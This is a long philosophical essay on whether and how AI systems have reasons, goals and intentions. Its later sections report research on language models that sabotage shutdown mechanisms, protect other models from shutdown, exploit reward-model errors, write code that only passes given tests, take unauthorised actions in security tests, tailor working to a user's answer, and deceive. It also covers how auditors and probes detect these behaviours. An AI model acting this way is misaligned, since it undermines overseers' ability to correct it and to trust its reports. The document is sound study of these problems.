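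Some philosophers think that AI systems can have motivating reasons in a limited sense. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a "functional picture", on which a system's motivating reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output. The system need not be aware of this information, and the information need not be true.

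Baum and colleagues' main example is a hiring manager, Herbert, who would put an applicant called April in his top three, but the software he uses does not. The software may be biased against her as a Black woman, or its output may reflect the fact that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. If Herbert can't tell which, any decision he makes about her will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues argue that he also can't be fully responsible for it, because he doesn't know whether following the software's advice would mean discriminating against her.

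Herbert needs to know whether he and the software disagree about the facts, such as how much experience April has, or about what the facts count for. A fact can be a reason for or against hiring someone, but it can also cancel another reason. Suppose April studied at Yale, but her mother bribed the university to admit her. The bribe might count against her, stop her degree from counting in her favour, or do both.

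Baum and colleagues point out that a single what-if answer can't separate these roles. Let Y be 1 if April went to Yale and B be 1 if there was a bribe, and consider two ways of scoring her:

2Y(1 − B) − B

2Y − 3B

Each formula gives −1 with both the Yale degree and the bribe, and 2 without the bribe. So under either formula, Herbert would hear that the software would have recommended April if not for the bribe. But under the first formula, the bribe cancels the value of the degree and counts slightly against her, while under the second, the degree keeps its value and the bribe counts heavily against her.

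An interventionist can reply that Herbert should ask another what-if question. If the bribe had failed and April had not gone to Yale, the formulas would give −1 and −3. The reply is correct, but Herbert won't see why the extra question matters unless he already knows that reasons can cancel one another. A panel like Steerling-8B's would not prompt him to ask it. Contributions at the last step add up, so no concept there can cancel another. If the backbone had discounted the degree because of the bribe, the panel might show only a small contribution from "Yale", without showing why it was small.

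Baum and colleagues recognise that a system may have no decision process of the relevant kind, or one that people can't access or understand. They reply that explanations of human action also simplify, and that a simpler model can approximate a complex one near a particular case. They give the example of a model that labels a picture "wolf" because it contains snow, where a user can see at once from this short explanation that something is wrong.

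The functional picture requires less of a reason than Davidson did. Warren Quinn's man with the urge to turn on radios responds to the information that a radio is off, and this information helps determine what he does. On the functional picture, that information would seem to be his motivating reason, even though he sees nothing good about turning radios on. A "reason explanation" of this kind can therefore be correct without showing that the system saw anything in favour of its output. This may not matter to Herbert, who mainly needs to know what information the software relied on.

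### Justification without a motive

Another response is to stop looking for motivating reasons. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people affected by a system's decisions are mainly owed a justification, which requires only normative reasons. They doubt that anyone can recover a complex model's motivating reasons. They think simple stand-in models only rationalise individual decisions, because a straight line can match a curve near one point but not everywhere.

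They compare the situation to an appeal in an American court, where the appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what the trial judge was thinking. Similarly, if an algorithm gives Tom, a patient, a low place in the queue for a kidney, he can ask whether his place is fair given each patient's need, chance of a successful transplant and life expectancy. People can debate this without knowing how the algorithm works.

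Babic and colleagues conclude that a reliable and justifiable model can deserve trust even if nobody can explain it. They point out that doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. Understanding a model also doesn't guarantee trust in it. People would trust a perfectly transparent algorithm less if they saw that it gave patients a worse chance of a kidney for driving a red sports car.

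This is a persuasive account of what many people want when they complain about a decision. The parent might be satisfied to learn that the refusal was a mistake under any sensible policy, which can be shown without a panel. But motivating reasons are hard to leave out entirely. Babic and colleagues say in a footnote that it would matter if the trial judge had taken a bribe. They also suggest that a patient's race or religion should perhaps never affect the decision, whatever the consequences. Checking whether an algorithm complies with that rule requires finding out what it relied on.

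Reliability raises a similar problem. Baum and colleagues want a system to respond to good reasons across a wide range of situations, not just be right by luck. The wolf detector could do very well in tests where every wolf stands in snow, and each correct answer would be easy to justify by pointing to the wolf, but the detector would still fail in summer. Likewise, a chatbot company might have a good defence of its policy on dangerous chemicals, but that defence would not answer the parent's complaint if the chatbot had turned them away because their English sounded foreign.

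## The view that reasons are read from patterns of behaviour

A parent who suspects that the chatbot turned them away because of their English can test this without looking inside it. They can send the same question in a native speaker's English, send a harmless question in their own, and compare the replies. Interpretationists think there is no further fact about the model's reason behind the pattern of replies, whereas most people would treat the replies as clues to a hidden reason. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) counts both Davidson and Daniel Dennett as interpretationists. Davidson also held that reasons are causes. Dennett's version of interpretationism is the best known for machines.

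### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, a person uses the laws of physics and facts about what the thing is made of. From the *design stance*, she assumes that its parts will work as designed, as when she consults a diagram of a chainsaw. From the *intentional stance*, she treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true.

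Someone could predict a chess computer's moves in three ways. She could calculate the flow of electrons or trace millions of lines of code. Or she could assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, rank its legal moves from best to worst, and expect one of the top four or so. This last method, the intentional stance, is less accurate, but it is the only one she could use during a game. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance".

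### When a pattern is real

This can make beliefs sound like a convenient fiction. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replies that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a "bit map", which lists every item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Suppose a picture is made of 900 dots, each black or white. Its bit map takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, "ten black, then ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88..." takes far fewer.

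The same test can apply to a chatbot. Suppose it has answered or refused 1,000 requests, so a list of its decisions takes 1,000 bits. The rule "it refuses people who seem to want to hurt someone" matches all but 30 of those decisions. Picking out one request from 1,000 takes about ten bits, so listing the exceptions takes about 300. The pattern is real if stating the rule takes fewer than the remaining 700 bits.

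The rule's length in bits is hard to measure, because a reader must already know what wanting to hurt someone looks like. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to interpret it that way. This is similar to limiting the maps that researchers may use when they look for a high-level account in a network.

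Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and any other cell turns off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly, and no part of it is hidden. Yet some arrangements of cells drift across the grid, others destroy them, and in principle an engineer could build a general-purpose computer from such pieces. By one estimate, a machine of this kind would need about ten trillion cells, on a screen three kilometres across.

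Suppose the machine is playing chess against itself. An observer who updates the cells one by one will never make a mistake, but may never notice the game. Another observer, who guesses that the machine is playing chess, can work out White's likely next move in her head. She may be wrong, because the chess program may play badly or stray cells may wreck the machine, but she doesn't have to track trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

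If Dennett is right, a transparent causal pathway is not enough for knowing a system's reasons, since the first observer has such a pathway and still misses the reasons. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* describes how Dennett extended the point to an alien, suggested by Robert Nozick, that can compute every physical chain of causes around it. If the alien never takes a higher stance, it misses something real. A transparent pathway is not necessary either, since anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick comes at them without tracing nerve signals.

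Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour also exists, more cleanly, among structures in the brain. Dennett disagrees, because many small processes can together produce orderly behaviour even if none of them contains that order. For example, a bird's wing is well designed to suit the principles of aerodynamics, but the bird doesn't need to contain a statement of them. So if researchers searched a chatbot for a state that meant "this is dangerous" and found none, Dennett could still say that it refuses requests because they are dangerous.

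### Judging an automated decision

Zerilli uses Dennett's theory to defend simplified explanations of decisions by neural networks. He argues that an explanation is often good enough for judging whether a decision was justified if it takes the form of a belief and a goal and predicts the system's behaviour well. People already accept such explanations from one another. When a council bans tall buildings, for example, residents want to hear that it believed the ban would protect a park, and scans of the councillors' brains would not help them.

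His main example is a network that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Its goal is to assign a score, so most of the explanation lies in what it "believes" about which prisoners reoffend. If a prisoner learned that the network associated Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing with high risk, he would have legal grounds to challenge his score without knowing how the network combined its 80 inputs.

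Zerilli recognises that people sometimes need a deeper explanation, such as when the simple one predicts badly or when engineers want to repair or improve the system. People may also know a system's reason without knowing what to make of it. For example, one system associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia. The likely explanation is that hospitals treat asthmatics more aggressively, and a doctor who did not know this could draw a dangerous conclusion. People also reasonably expect a full account of very simple systems, because these systems do so little that resembles deciding.

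The argument's weak point is its reliance on prediction. Suppose a risk tool uses only age and criminal history, but both are correlated with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the tool's scores well. Zerilli accepts that this explanation would be somewhat misleading but still considers it valuable. It reveals whom the tool affects, but someone using it to correct the tool would look for a race input that doesn't exist. Zerilli also assumes that the systems are too unsophisticated to have ulterior motives, which is safer to assume of a risk tool than of a current language model.

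Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, objects to the comparison with people that defenders of simplified explanations often make. They point out that people are also poor judges of why they act. In one experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the pictures. Most participants didn't notice and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

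Peters points out that when the researchers later offered the same pair of faces, participants tended to choose the one they had defended. In a similar study of political opinions, participants still held the altered opinion a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it. Peters argues that giving a reason commits a person to acting on it. For example, a recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience can expect criticism if she ignores experience the next day.

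The AI systems Peters has in mind use one model to make decisions and another to explain them. The second model doesn't influence the first, so if it cites age when a decision really depended on ethnicity, its explanations will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A judge who made the same mistake might start to give age the weight she said it had.

This is a real difference, but it concerns future decisions. The participants' reasons became true of their later choices but remained false of the first, and the parent is asking about a decision like the first. A chatbot that explains itself also differs from the systems Peters discusses, because its explanation becomes part of the text it continues. That could make its later replies in the same conversation more consistent with the reason it gave, but it would not normally affect how the chatbot treats the next parent.

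### A definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact test for what a system was trying to achieve, which neither writer provides. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants, but she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow.

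The formal version compares the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, with an alternative policy π̂. The agent intends an outcome if the outcome belongs to a set Y for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it in settings W]

U is the agent's utility, a number that measures how well things go by the agent's own standards, and E is the average over chance outcomes. A "setting" is one way that chance events could turn out, and W contains the settings in which Y is guaranteed. Neither Y nor W may contain anything unnecessary, so the inequality must fail for any smaller set.

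In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob, the garage 60 and Alice's car nothing (these numbers are invented). Burning the garage then gives him 100 − 60 = 40. The question is what would make leaving the garage alone at least as good for him.

| What Bob is guaranteed | Utility of leaving the garage alone | At least 40? |
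|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The destruction of Alice's car | 0 | No |
| The insurance money | 100 | Yes |
| Both | 100 | Yes, but the money alone is enough |

Bob therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would destroy it. The last row shows why the definition excludes anything unnecessary. Otherwise, destroying the car would count as intended whenever it happened along with getting the money.

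Y can contain several outcomes because people often act for several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity at a cost of 50, and gains 40 each from helping people, impressing her friends and paying less tax. Giving is worth 120 − 50 = 70 to her. If she kept her money and were guaranteed one of these benefits anyway, that would be worth only 40, but if she were guaranteed two, it would be worth 80. She intends all three benefits, because each belongs to a pair that would make keeping her money at least as good as giving, and neither benefit in the pair would be enough alone. She doesn't intend to get the charity's newsletter, which she doesn't care about, because it belongs to no such pair.

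The settings exclude lucky outcomes from what counts as intended. Ward and colleagues describe an algorithm that picks videos to maximise viewing time. If a user happens to fall asleep with the app running, viewing time would go up whatever the algorithm had picked, so the algorithm did not intend that outcome.

This definition requires knowledge of the agent's utility and of how it takes the world to work. To avoid that, Ward and colleagues give a second definition that refers only to behaviour. Let M be the agent's environment and Γ(M) the policy it adopts there. The agent intends Y if

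Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y already secured)

again with nothing unnecessary in Y. In other words, an observer secures the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent chooses the best policy in every altered environment, and sticks to its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

This interventionist test meets Woodward's minimal condition, with the outcome as the cause and the agent's policy as the effect. The observer changes the situation the agent faces rather than any unit in its network, so someone without access to the chatbot's weights could try it. If the chatbot refuses in order to prevent a poisoning, it should answer once a poisoning is impossible, perhaps because the parent has thrown out every cleaning product in the house. If it refuses in order to obey a company rule, it should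 still refuse.

Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This change is some evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

In a stranger result, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

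Either way, the added sentence did more than secure an outcome, so it has the same fault as a pill that works through the ritual of taking it. A better experiment would include a control in which the user names the explosive without claiming to know the recipe. Such faults are hard to avoid with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that changing the context easily alters what a model believes, and that models readily treat a described situation as an instruction to play a role. The chatbot may therefore not believe that the cleaning products are gone.

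### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block makes the classic objection to reading minds from behaviour. He argues that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation although only one of them is intelligent, because of how each processes information. He allows that intelligent beings may work differently from people. It would be chauvinism, he says, to call friendly Martians unintelligent because their psychological mechanisms turned out to be very different from ours.

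His example is a machine that stores a list of every possible typed conversation of, say, an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each further remark, it finds a conversation that matches everything so far and again prints the next line. It could discuss chess or grief as well as a person does, but it only looks things up. We could predict its behaviour very well by taking the intentional stance, so an interpretationist seems committed to saying that it has beliefs.

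One reply is that the machine could not exist. Even if people had only ten remarks to choose from at each turn, a hundred turns would allow 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that converses this well must produce its replies from something far more compact than a list of conversations, so its behaviour is good evidence of suitable internal processes. Block can accept this, because his argument is about what intelligence is, and an imaginary machine is enough to make that argument.

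An interpretationist can also deny that the machine behaves just like a person, since it cannot reply once the hour is up, but a longer list would let it converse for any chosen length of time. Or she can say that the replies do show intelligence, which belongs to whoever decided which conversations were sensible. This seems right, but it concedes most of Block's point, because it locates the intelligence by looking at how the replies were produced. The objection is therefore stronger against interpretationism as a definition of having reasons than against the use of behaviour as evidence for them.

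### Whether language models qualify

No language model is a table of every conversation, but critics suspect that language models have memorised many of their answers. Goldstein and Levinstein considered this suspicion in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) as part of asking whether language models meet both the inner and the behavioural conditions for having beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the models meet the inner conditions. Philosophers variously require that an inner state carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in sensible reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein find evidence for all five. Their central case is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers could tell from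 its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

Being able to decode information from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it, so Goldstein and Levinstein also point to a test in which researchers edit the activations that seem to represent a square and check whether the model's moves change to suit the altered board. Memorisation can't explain the model's success, because when researchers left all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of its training data, the model played those games just as well.

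Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about behaviour. For an interpretationist, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, so the actions must form a stable pattern. The best evidence that they do comes from coding agents, which break a large task into parts, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as wanting to finish the task and having beliefs about the code.

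But users set these agents' goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Raphaël Millière's (2025) argument that current training gives models shallow habits that depend on the prompt, and no real ability to weigh one norm against another. They consider instability the most serious threat, because a small change in wording can produce very different behaviour.

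They suggest two responses. Each conversation may involve a separate agent, so the one playing chess today has no interest in yesterday's poetry. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the variation, and the model sometimes says what it doesn't believe. The first response keeps the attribution by limiting the agent to a single conversation, so it would leave the parent with a reason that held only for that conversation. The second predicts that the model's answers should change with what would please the user.

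According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2025 that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. This argument does not address stability, which matters if the point of attributing a desire is to predict what the model will do next. Goldstein and Levinstein expect faster progress on theories that require inner representations, because researchers have perfect access to a model's internals but rather limited evidence of its behaviour.

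### Alike outside, different inside

The interpretationist and the causal views agree more often than their definitions suggest. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. At first it memorised the sums it trained on and failed at new ones, but later it learned a general method. The early and late versions gave the same answers to the training sums, but an interpretationist can still say they differ, because they gave different answers to other sums.

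The views disagree about systems that give the same output for every possible input, such as the pairwise and shortcut circuits for judging pairs of pictures. A causal theorist can say that only one of the circuits bases its answer on whether the second pair is alike, while an interpretationist sees no difference in their reasons. Dennett allows that two people may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and both predict it well enough to get rich by betting. There may then be no fact about which person is right.

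An engineer could face this disagreement over a chatbot. Suppose one unit adds 1.0 to the score of "Sorry" when a question contains foreign-sounding English, and another unit subtracts 1.0 in the same cases. The two cancel out, so the chatbot treats people alike however they write. An interpretationist will say that a person's English is no part of the chatbot's reasons for refusing. The panel will still list the 1.0, and removing either unit would change how the chatbot treats some people. If further training weakened only the second unit, the chatbot would begin refusing those people, and tests of its earlier behaviour would not have revealed this risk.

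## What causal evidence shows about a model's goals and deception

The chatbot with two cancelling units has a weakness that doesn't show in its behaviour, but nobody would call this deception. Developers worry more that a model might behave well only because doing so serves a purpose they never intended, or that it might tell people things that it represents as false. Both worries concern a model's reasons, and both have led researchers to look for evidence inside models as well as in their behaviour.

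### What the two claims require

To say that a system has a goal is to say what it would do to reach an outcome if circumstances changed. Suppose a coding agent edits a program until it passes all its tests. The agent may be aiming at a working program or only at passing the tests, and if the tests are good, it will behave the same way in both cases. If one test is wrong, an agent that aims at a working program will report it, while an agent that aims only at passing will write whatever code the test requires. A system with a goal should also look for another route if someone blocks the usual one, and should stop once the outcome is secure, which is how Ward and colleagues test for intention.

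In symbols, an agent with the goal G chooses, in circumstances c, the action a that it expects to make G most likely:

a(c) = the action with the highest P(G | a, c)

An agent with a habit takes a fixed action whenever it meets a certain cue. It may act the same as an agent with a goal in every situation anyone has tried, and a record of one run gives the action for only one value of c.

Showing that a system is deceptive requires more than showing that it said something false. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind define strategic deception, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to bring something about. This excludes honest mistakes, invented facts, and false statements that the system represents as false but does not want anyone to believe, such as an actor's lines.

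Suppose a customer asks a company's chatbot whether they can cancel a subscription online. The chatbot answers "No", which is false. "No" scored 8.0 and "Yes" 7.2, and a unit labelled "customer retention" contributed 1.5 more to "No" than to "Yes". Without that unit, the chatbot would have correctly answered "Yes", so the unit is a difference-maker. This does not establish that the chatbot lied to keep a customer.

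But the figures would be the same if the chatbot had learned from old help pages about keeping customers, which were correct when they said that people had to phone. The unit would then carry outdated information. They would also be the same if "No" had been a common word in conversations about cancelling. The chatbot wouldn't represent its answer as false or aim to keep anyone in either case, so the effect of one unit on one output can't establish either claim.

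### Shutdown and unclear instructions

In 2025, Palisade Research tested language models in a simulated environment where they worked through a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Palisade reported that some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. They might have been trying to preserve themselves. The user had also told them to finish the problems, so they might instead have been trying to do that, or have been unsure which instruction took priority.

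To show how to tell simple motives from complex ones, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda recommend an investigation that Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan carried out at Google DeepMind that year. The two researchers built a similar environment, read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then changed the instructions to see which explanation predicted the results. They counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately, so stopping to save its answers counted as resistance.

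| Version of the environment | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning of a possible shutdown, with an instruction to allow it | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same instruction, plus a warning that the shutdown will wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the task is finished | 100% |

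Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs each.

A model that resists in order to survive should resist at least as much when it learns that the shutdown will wipe it, and should still resist after finishing its task. A model that resists in order to finish should comply once it has finished, and a model that is confused about priorities should comply once they are clear. The results from these versions fit the last two explanations much better, and so does the written reasoning. In a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply, it wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. After an advance warning, it failed to comply less often, but it raised this possibility in 89% of those failures.

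The study doesn't rule out a weak preference for survival. A thousand runs without resistance are compatible with a true resistance rate of up to about 0.3%. Gemini may also have doubted that the threat was real. The clearer instructions not only ranked the two demands but also told the model to keep asking for problems. Without this second instruction, Gemini had sometimes stopped altogether because it believed this was how to comply. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the environment is too noisy to measure a mild preference.

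A deeper objection is that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what people who worry about self-preservation expect, since a system can achieve hardly any goal once it is switched off. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that resists being switched off because it hasn't yet fetched the coffee. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs the dangerous reasoning but doesn't remove it. This is a fair point about risk, but a developer can change a goal that comes from the prompt by changing the prompt. A goal that a model carried from one conversation to the next would be much harder to deal with, and the experiment is evidence against a strong goal of that kind in these models.

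Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. The rate depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey this instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, than in the user's message. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had tried some of Palisade's clarified instructions in their own environment and found them less effective than their own wording. Clear instructions therefore remove the resistance with some wordings but not others, which counts against a single strong drive.

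Similar questions arise when models protect one another. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to prevent the shutdown of other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing a human tendency to protect others, avoiding harm to agents in general, or showing something like solidarity among AI systems. These explanations also predict different behavior. An aversion to harming agents should extend to people and animals, while solidarity among AI systems should not. Neither should have much effect if the other model can be restored unharmed.

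All these experiments change the situation a model faces rather than its units. A list of the units active in one run where Gemini resisted could have fitted an explanation based on survival, persistence or confusion equally well.

### A hidden objective and four teams

A goal that never appears in the prompt is harder to find. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model such a goal to see whether investigators could discover it. Language models learn partly from a *reward model*, a second network that scores their replies in place of a person. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude on fabricated documents describing the errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

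The model also exploited the other five, although nothing in its training had rewarded it for doing so. The description "It does whatever it believes reward models score highly" predicts this result, whereas there would be no reason to expect it if the model had learned 47 separate habits. A good high-level account should succeed on new cases, so the researchers had better grounds for speaking of an objective than any single reply would have given them.

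Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it, and three found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. But it lacked the training data as well as the weights, and the data included documents about the errors that the model was exploiting. The comparison therefore can't show how much access to the weights contributed. Even without this problem, one failure by one team would be weak evidence.

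Internal tools looked less useful in a larger follow-up study. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers also trained every model, by a weaker or a stronger method, not to admit to its behaviour. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of human teams, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

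| Tools available to the agent | Share of runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus a second model that writes many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0%, depending on the kind of prompt |
| Conversation plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or edit activations helped the agent mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. For those models, its average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

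The agent often failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One model wrote code that worked only for the given test cases and presented it as a complete solution. A sparse autoencoder showed highly relevant active features, for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. It did better with a model biased against regulating AI, where features concerning AI governance raised its success from 1 run in 16 to 8, though two of the methods based on varied prompts reached 15. A list of active features can suggest where to look, but someone still has to form a hypothesis about the model's behavior and test it.

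Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might use the tools better. Their models also acquired their behaviours through narrow extra training, which may make them easier to investigate than a model whose goals emerged during ordinary training. Most of the 14 behaviours are closer to habits than to goals, so an investigator can discover that a model always flatters people without learning whether it does so to achieve a goal.

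Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to make internal evidence easier to use by turning it into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. On a benchmark in which agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than agents without them. They could succeed even without the model's training data, so the benchmark isolated a benefit of internal access that the 2025 game could not.

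The descriptions also suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so in its reply. Such beliefs matter for claims about a model's goals, because a model may act differently when it thinks the consequences are real. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic researchers weakened an earlier model's internal sense of being tested, its measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Relying on the original tests alone would have meant overestimating how well the model behaves.

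A description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation without being a true account of what the model believes, because training rewards only the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their cases with independent methods, including changing the prompt.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

A causal trace comes closest to revealing a reason in an arithmetic example that Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025. A user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for the value of 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and says they worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku replies with what looks like ordinary working, giving the cosine as 0.8 and multiplying by 5 to get 4. The cosine is about 0.76, or about 0.92 if the angle is in degrees.

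To find out where the 0.8 came from, Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable stand-in for the model, in which sparse features replace many of the neurons, and diagrammed which features contributed to which as the model wrote that number. In the diagram, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the 5 in the next step. In effect, Haiku had divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to the user's answer. When the researchers suppressed features along this path in the model itself, later features changed as expected from the diagram. When the question involved the square root of 0.64, which is easy, the diagram showed a real calculation instead.

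Davidson thought reasons require this kind of evidence. Two considerations could make sense of writing "0.8": that the cosine is 0.8, and that 0.8 leads to the user's answer. Haiku's written working implies that it wrote "0.8" because of the first, but the trace shows that it did so because of the second. The meaning of the features also seems to matter to their effect, unlike the meaning of the soprano's words. A feature for 4 leads to 0.8 because 4 divided by 5 is 0.8.

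Several assumptions still separate the diagram from a reason. The stand-in only approximates the model, and Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The features also have to mean what their labels say, which concept leakage can make false. And the dependence has to be a pattern and not an accident of one prompt. If a is the user's answer and x the cosine that Haiku reports, the explanation implies that

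x = a / 5

so a user who suggested 3 should see a cosine of 0.6, and one who suggested 2 should see 0.4. Anyone can check this without looking inside the model.

Even if these predictions are correct, they don't show what Haiku's reason was. It may have treated the user's answer as evidence, since someone who has done the sum by hand is often right, or it may have been trying to please the user. A researcher could test this with a prompt in which the user says that a friend's calculator gave 4 but that they are hoping for 3. Haiku should work backwards from 4 if it treats suggestions as evidence, and from 3 if it is trying to please.

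The trace also doesn't show that Haiku was deceiving anyone. Haiku's working misrepresents how it reached the answer, but deception would require Haiku to represent that working as false and to have a goal of getting the user to believe it. Haiku may have had no representation of how it arrived at 0.8.

The longer a behaviour lasts, the harder it is to infer the reason for it from a trace. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described several security incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It attributed the incidents partly to "motivated reasoning", the term Lindsey and colleagues had used for the cosine example, and also to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. These explanations cover long series of decisions, and Anthropic said its in-depth analysis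 was still under way.

### Probes for deception

Other researchers skip the full trace and look for a sign of deception in a model's activations. The simplest tool is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here each h is an activation, and the researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the score s is high for examples labelled deceptive and low for examples labelled honest. The weights belong to the probe, and the model never uses them.

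In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. They used simple training examples, some contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest and others taken from short role-plays. They then tested the probes on more realistic situations, such as one in which the model conceals insider trading. Given a random deceptive response and a random honest one, the probes scored the deceptive one higher between 96% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the test. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

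These results are impressive, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the probes not good enough to be a robust defence. One difficulty is that deception may be rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, a probe this good will catch at least 95 of them, but it will also flag about 1% of the other 99,900, so only about one flagged response in eleven will be deceptive. The false alarm rate could also be much higher in conversations that mention deception, because the 1% was measured on conversations unrelated to it.

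Smith, Chughtai and Nanda raise a more basic problem. Testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the three argue that nobody has enough of them. They adapt a scale that biologists use for deception in animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without any thought of what its owner believes. Of the three examples, only a poker player's bluff is strategic deception, because the player bluffs for the sake of what it will make an opponent believe.

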